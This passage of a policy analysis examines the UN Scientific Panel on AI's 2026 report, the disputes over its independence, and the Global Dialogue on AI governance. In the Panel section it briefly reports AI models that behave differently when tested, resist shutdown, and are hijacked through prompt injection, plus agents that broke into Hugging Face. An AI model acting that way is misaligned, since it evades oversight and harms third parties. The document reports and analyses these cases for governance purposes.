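The Panel also favours speed. Members first met in March 2026 and published their report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person plenary and more than 60 online meetings. An eight-year cycle would be useless for AI, but the report shows signs of haste. In the executive summary, members say that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In a later chapter, the figure is roughly 60%, for the United States only, with a baseline of 1940. Members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "unanimous", and cite the Compact as the wrong annex of the Pact. None of these errors changes a finding. The IPCC's several rounds of outside review might have caught them,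 but the Panel planned its wider consultation with outside experts for after publication.

### What the Panel reported in July 2026

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI was improving faster than people's ability to measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. One study found that the length of software tasks leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. Panel members wrote that if that continued, AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own) would soon finish work that takes programmers days or weeks.

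Safeguards lagged behind, partly because developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently than they would in use. In laboratory settings, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Agents are also easy to hijack. Attackers hid instructions in the documents and code that widely used coding agents read, and tricked the agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The Panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

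Members acknowledged the limits of the evidence and described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. On jobs, for instance, one study found a relative decline of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment or wages. The Panel also could not say whether time saved on individual tasks would lead to economy-wide growth, or how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument but found little evidence about which work.

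Some of this restrains optimists, as Harakka hoped, by offering precise evidence to ministers who have heard that AI will transform education. The Panel describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. An ordinary chatbot improved their scores on practice problems by 48%, and a version designed to give hints improved them by 127%. But when researchers tested the students later, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed.

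The Panel gives much less help with the dystopian extreme. The IPCC assigns probabilities to its terms, so "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. The Panel's "may" could cover anything from a remote chance to an even one, so an optimist and a pessimist could both accept it without changing their minds. Nobody can calculate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe from past cases, but the Panel could have reported a range of expert estimates, as it did for AI's effect on productivity.

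### Does the report make recommendations?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* has no list or chapter of recommendations, though press accounts can give the impression that it makes them. Moon (2026), in *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, presents the report as a call for better safeguards. On its own page for the report, the Panel gives a "central warning", rather than a recommendation, that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

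Several passages come close to recommending policy, though. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". It wants human oversight of AI agents to become a measurable objective, and it wants rules on liability and incident reporting to take account of who controls an agent. It argues against banning all generative AI for minors, since a ban would block useful applications in education and healthcare. It also calls structured dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical" and a UN platform "one promising option", though as a UN body it has an interest in that conclusion.

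These are effectively recommendations, but most are not addressed to anyone in particular and have no deadline or order of priority. A government could learn the general direction from them, but not which law to change.

### The dispute over the Panel's independence

Rebecca Finlay made the case for the Panel in Tech Policy Press on the day it published. She heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) argues that governments can act together for long only if they share a scientific foundation. Her examples are the International Civil Aviation Organization, which replaced a patchwork of national aviation rules with one framework, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Neither is a close match, because the aviation agency sets standards and CERN does original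 research, whereas the Panel can only review other people's work. More practically, she proposes that the Dialogue produce a roadmap connecting existing efforts, such as scientific reports on AI safety, while the Panel supplies the evidence. She also wants to link the Panel with the work of government institutes that test AI. She adds that rigour isn't enough and that scientists must also publish, debate and revise their work openly.

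A week later, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel had not been open enough. They stressed that they had no evidence of "capture", meaning control by outside interests, but complained that nobody outside the Panel could check for it.

Tucker and colleagues are largely right about members' interests, but they go too far in claiming that the Panel's founding documents don't address independence at all. Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose conflicts, though not publicly. The Panel's report lists each member's name and country but not their employer, so a reader can't tell who works for an AI company. The IPCC also keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them, and the Panel mentions no such committee. Tucker and colleagues want the declarations published as well, as the European Medicines Agency does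 in a searchable database.

The report names the Panel's donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology wealth. It gives no amounts or conditions. Governments had asked for contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", and naming four donors meets that request only minimally.

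On the complaint about disagreement, Tucker and colleagues quote the Panel as noting that "no member endorses every point", but the actual wording is that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", which leaves open whether anyone dissented. The Panel does describe disputes in the research, such as economic forecasts that differ by a factor of ten. It never shows a dispute among its own 40 members, though it would be remarkable if there were none. At the vote in February, the United Kingdom had urged members to agree how they would handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure, but the July report doesn't contain one.

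Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel criticises developers for testing themselves and then relies on developers' evidence. The objection is fair for the passage on cyberattacks, which draws on Anthropic's account of what its own model, Mythos, could do. However, the passage also cites Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The Panel's reliance on Anthropic is less worrying because an outside organisation has confirmed part of the company's account.

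Their criticism that the Panel gives catastrophic risk too much prominence and everyday harm too little is harder to settle. It seems wrong if prominence is measured by length, because members devote whole chapters to human rights, children, culture and the economy. But the public message emphasised catastrophic risk. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, by then the Panel's co-chair, as saying at the launch that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The "evidence dilemma" comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an earlier assessment that Bengio also led. Finlay would probably call that coherence between scientific efforts. Tucker and colleagues observe that the emphasis matches the research of some prominent members, and that readers can't tell whether it reflects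 a considered judgement or just who sits on the Panel. The Panel could answer them by explaining how it chose its topics, but it says only that it focused on "some of the most pressing" ones.

These critics are least convincing on regulation, where they accuse the Panel of dwelling on governance failures instead of building on existing laws. Panel members cite the EU's rules on reporting serious AI incidents and more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, and they conclude that most of the necessary instruments already exist.

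The article discloses that Dignum, one of the critics, sat on the Advisory Body and so had helped to propose what she was criticising. It also discloses that Tech Policy Press has received grants from the Omidyar Network, whose fund supports the Panel. The outlet published severe criticism despite the shared funder. Neither its funding note nor the Panel's gives amounts.

### The dispute over responsibility

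On 16 July, the outlet published *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026), which objects to the Panel's definition of AI. Salvaggio traces how official definitions have changed. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". It dropped that phrase in 2023, along with the statement that systems are "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The EU restored "designed" in 2024. The Panel then left out both design and objectives, describing AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio fears that governments without their own experts will copy this language and overlook the companies that make the decisions.

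The definition does leave out AI's makers, a change the OECD had begun. Salvaggio finds other telling examples, such as the Panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users. That wording leaves out the companies that trained the chatbots in ways that rewarded flattery and then released them.

But Salvaggio goes too far in calling the people responsible "effectively absent". The Panel writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and that decisions about training data, safeguards and release often "sit inside private firms". The charge that the Panel ignores the limits of benchmarks is also wrong, since it explains in the same chapter that models may have memorised the answers and that many tests have become too easy. Salvaggio also argues that warnings of catastrophe work as "free advertising" for AI companies, but that has no bearing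 on whether the warnings are correct.

The two disputes came together in September, when the Panel published its first thematic brief. The brief concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the incident was a failure of corporate oversight. They object that the Panel treated it mainly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents pursued goals their makers did not intend.

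They are right about the emphasis. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI identifies the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but its "more insidious and grave concern" is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. The two explanations are compatible, though. A regulator assigning liability needs to know what OpenAI failed to do. To judge whether better security would be enough next time, the regulator also needs to know why the agents attacked another company.

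The press release also clears up one of the questions from July. Tucker and colleagues had said it was unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's texts. The Panel has now stated that its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval" and that its secretariat does not direct its scientific work. It was describing itself in general terms, not replying to critics, and it did not address members' interests, the size of donations or internal disagreement.

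The Panel's next annual report is due for the Dialogue in New York in May 2027. After that, governments can reconsider the Panel's terms in their planned review of the Compact.

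## Has the Global Dialogue given more countries and groups a say?

Since the Compact, many more governments have been able to speak about AI at the UN, but they have gained little power to make decisions. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, and its only formal product was a summary that the two chairs wrote themselves. Companies and civil society took part with even less influence. The UN's internet forum, which Komaitis wanted to protect in 2024, has become permanent. The global AI fund, another worry from that year, was still only a proposal in mid-2026.

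### The rules of the Dialogue

Governments set the rules for the Dialogue and the Panel in UN General Assembly resolution 79/325. The Dialogue meets every year for up to two days alongside another UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. The resolution restores the yearly schedule that negotiators had dropped from the Compact. Each meeting has a plenary for all stakeholders, a segment for senior government figures, a presentation of the Panel's report and thematic discussions. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, who choose the main topics and write the summary.

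Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that governments don't negotiate the summary, which reduces its political weight. A government that dislikes a passage can ignore it. But this also lets the co-chairs record disagreements that negotiators might have deleted.

The co-chairs of the second Dialogue have the harder task of consulting governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, as input to the 2027 review of the Compact. At that review, governments may also decide whether the Dialogue continues on its present terms. The resolution calls for annual meetings but names host events only for 2026 and 2027.

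Outside groups had little influence on these rules. The United Nations' timetable of the 2025 talks, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, lists two short sessions for them, one of which was only an "information session", and 12 for governments. Organisations could also send written comments, but only until 21 February, almost a month before the first draft came out.

### Two days in Geneva

The preparations for the first meeting were more open. The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, held six months of consultations in person, online and in writing. They received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa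 and that civil society sent the largest share. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

The session took place on 6 and 7 July. The co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a higher count of over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. The United Nations' official page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, gives a figure of 163 delegations.

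Even the lower figure is a large change, because only 75 member states had belonged to any of the seven initiatives that the Advisory Body examined. More than 80 of the delegations must therefore have come from countries outside all of them. Getting to Geneva was still harder for some people. According to an attendee's notes, Richardson's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (2026), African representatives complained that high visa refusal rates keep their experts out of such meetings.

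The discussions had four themes: AI's opportunities and effects, the divide between countries, safety and the compatibility of national rules, and human rights and oversight. Guterres proposed a child safety pledge and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, to an event that more than 60 ministers attended. She promoted AI adoption and economic growth. According to Richardson, she also wanted governments to treat industry as a full partner because companies often understand AI development better than governments do. Aneja and Gupta exaggerate when they write of the "absence" of the United States, but they also suggest "peripheral", which is accurate.

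China was more supportive. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and for a focus on capacity-building, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). He also said countries should be free to choose AI products without pressure to take sides. But China was also building its own channel. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai.

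The co-chairs released their 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from New York University. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
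- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them takes sustained investment.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

Hardly any government would object to these statements, so they give little guidance on what to do next. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that the co-chairs also acknowledged differing views on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Those are most of the things governments would have to settle before acting together.

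### Consultation without power

Tech Policy Press published an article supporting the Dialogue ten months before it met. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, expected it to put more than 100 countries, many of them in the Global South, on an equal footing in shaping AI governance. They also liked the resolution's definite mandates and timelines, which they contrasted with the vagueness of most UN agreements. But they wanted the UN to involve outside groups from the start and explain how those groups' contributions affected the outcome. Manger wrote in a personal capacity, but she wasn't a detached observer, because she leads on UN AI governance at the German foreign office.

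In *The Internet Had a North Star* (2026), published a week after the session, Komaitis argues that the Dialogue didn't meet that standard. He distinguishes consultation, in which organisers occasionally invite people to speak, from collaboration, in which participants share responsibility. On the internet, engineers wrote the standards, companies built the services and governments set broad policy. He thinks AI needs a similar division of labour because the relevant knowledge is spread among companies, universities and open-source developers. In Geneva, he writes, such groups were "mere guests rather than co-governors". He thinks a deeper problem is that governments haven't agreed on what AI is for, whereas the internet's architects agreed that networks should be able to connect with each other.

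The evidence mostly supports him about outside groups. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions complain that they had few chances to engage with governments directly and that women and Indigenous peoples were poorly represented. They wanted the summary to call for bans or moratoria on some uses of AI and to endorse a precautionary approach. Neither request is among the four areas of convergence. Capacity, the governments' first priority, is in two of the four, while safety, which most other groups ranked first, appears mainly as the protection of children. An area of convergence only shows where people agreed, so this doesn't prove that the co-chairs ignored anyone, but the four areas look a lot like the governments' own list of priorities.

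Komaitis is less convincing about poorer countries. He writes that their concerns about infrastructure and economic exclusion remained largely disconnected from the main discussions, but one of the Dialogue's four themes covered these concerns, and the co-chairs featured it prominently in their summary. Aneja and Gupta make almost the opposite complaint, that the Dialogue took for granted that more access to AI is desirable and put it ahead of safety and rights. Komaitis also lists military AI among the subjects that received little attention for the sake of harmony. Governments had excluded military AI from the Dialogue's remit a year earlier, so its absence is weak evidence that delegates in Geneva avoided it for that reason.

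Komaitis's internet model would add to the power of companies as well as civil society by giving both a formal share in governing AI. A handful of companies already make many of the most important decisions about AI, so civil society groups would need some protection against being outweighed, which Komaitis doesn't discuss.

### What UN officials think is feasible

UN officials had modest expectations. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reported from the AI for Good summit, a separate ITU event in Geneva that began as the Dialogue was ending. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. That would leave AI governed by national rules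 with effects abroad and by company policies that apply to users everywhere.

Some officials therefore see technical standards as the practical way forward. The ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models (the large models on which many AI products run) in March 2025, and at the summit it set up a group on verifying the identity of AI agents. Standards are usually voluntary, but they can determine what counts as safe if buyers and regulators rely on them. This route may not help the countries that the Dialogue was meant to include, because taking part requires engineers who can spend years on committees. China has organised for this more deliberately than most countries, and a state-backed Chinese academy leads the effort to build shared tests for AI models. *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar, 2026) advises the UN to encourage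 participation in standards work without trying to control it.

The ITU's AI for Good Global Commission is easy to confuse with the Dialogue, but only the Dialogue is open to every member state. The head of the ITU launched the Commission, a group of about 44 people, on 2 July with Rwanda's president and the chief executive of Salesforce. Tanner and colleagues report that its members include heads of state, leaders of UN agencies and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. It first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. It promotes access to AI and cannot make rules.

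The commission lacks representatives from civil society and academia. Critics objected in an open letter to Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of the ITU, whom Stokel-Walker mistakenly calls the UN Secretary-General. Their case is stronger than the one against the Dialogue, because civil society could at least attend and speak there.

### Governments' positions since September

Speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). These mentions show interest in AI but don't show support for the Dialogue.

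Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He was referring to discussions at the UN and elsewhere and did not name the Dialogue. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he had said in February that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. But a State Department official supported coordination on "real-world harms" shortly before the Geneva session, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). China called for shared global governance at the Security Council, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

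The Center on International Cooperation mentions in the same article that the two governments have also reached a narrow deal with each other on AI incidents. Other countries have reason to worry about this pattern because they take no part in bilateral talks.

The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea have to find the "common understandings" before or at the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. An understanding on child safety seems more likely than one on new institutions, given what the first co-chairs recorded. The ambassadors will also work with a new Secretary-General, as Guterres, who pressed for UN action on AI throughout his tenure, is stepping down. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical.

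### WSIS and the Internet Governance Forum

In 2024 Komaitis asked whether the Compact would absorb WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of WSIS. Governments instead completed the review separately and adopted the outcome by consensus on 17 December 2025. They also made the Internet Governance Forum a permanent part of the UN system, so it no longer depends on periodic renewal.

Governments disagreed about their own role in the forum. Some have argued since 2005 for a separate government track, which others fear would turn an open forum into a negotiating body. Under the compromise wording, governments have an important role and should talk more with everyone else, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a review by DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de domain. An expert group then recommended adapting existing ministerial meetings instead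 of adding a new track.

UN agencies are largely responsible for coordination between WSIS and the Compact. In April 2026 they presented a joint roadmap meant to prevent duplicated work. Negotiators had declined to attach a multi-stakeholder advisory group to the agencies' coordinating body, but in May the agencies created a consultation group of 15 to 20 members. This gave outside groups part of what governments had refused them, though again in a consultative role.

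The Forum's new status doesn't guarantee that it will get attention. DENIC observes that AI is displacing internet governance at political summits and that the two fields have few links. In May, a European internet meeting proposed that the Forum's advisory group and the Scientific Panel exchange non-voting representatives, but the advisory group left the proposal for later discussion. The Forum does have its own policy network on AI. The Forum meets in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, about halfway between the two Dialogues, and the civil society coalitions have urged the new co-chairs to attend.

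### Money for AI capacity

In the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building, and he reported on the options in 2025. Mishra and Manger describe three possible mechanisms: a global AI fund, a platform to coordinate existing regional funds, and a system to coordinate in-kind contributions such as computing time. They warn that technology companies might use donations to buy political influence or privileged access to new markets, and they want safeguards against this.

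None of these options requires anyone to pay. The global fund was still a proposal in July 2026, and in September the co-chairs recorded further calls for investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions.

The UN has made more progress in listing existing help. As part of the WSIS+20 outcome, governments asked UN agencies to map their work on AI capacity and report to the Dialogue. A UNESCO official presented the results on 7 July, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The agencies found 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, but only 87 involved more than one body. They offered 508 AI tools and 498 research products, but much less training. An online directory now helps governments find these resources. It may reduce duplication, but it doesn't give poorer countries the computing power they lack.

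Most countries have very little computing power for AI. According to the Panel's figures, which Tanner and colleagues cite, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the rest. AI use is also unequal, but less so. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Dialogue that AI use had reached 27% in the Global North and 15% in the Global South, and that the gap was widening.

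### Dependence and exclusion

More investment might not fix this imbalance. McNeil's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (2026), another Tech Policy Press article, argues that spreading AI and reducing the power of those who control it are different goals. A country can add capacity by building its own data centres through its own firms but gain little control, because it still relies on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. McNeil fears that a global fund would have the same effect if technology companies supplied its computing power, models and training, because recipients would learn to build on those companies' products.

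McNeil treats the fund as the Panel's own answer to concentrated power, but the Advisory Body had already proposed a fund in 2024. He also says concerns about concentrated power are largely absent from the Compact, although governments did acknowledge those concerns in it.

The counterargument is that exclusion does more harm than dependence. Komaitis, himself a critic of corporate power, writes that for much of the world the immediate challenge is to avoid "total economic exclusion" from the next technological revolution. AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) makes a similar case, arguing that companies are widening access through investment and partnerships. Business groups have an interest in selling the technology, but a country without data centres or trained engineers also has little control over AI and fewer means of gaining it.

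Recent events support McNeil's worry. Participants at a Brookings meeting in July 2026 said that many countries in a US-led supply-chain initiative wanted reassurance about access to American models after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. A decision in Washington could cut off upgrades for a hospital or ministry that had built its services on such a model.

Both harms are real. A fund would add more to dependence if it paid for credits on one company's cloud, because these would tie recipients to that company. Paying for local data, training and openly released models would leave recipients freer to change supplier, although they would still need chips that few countries can make.
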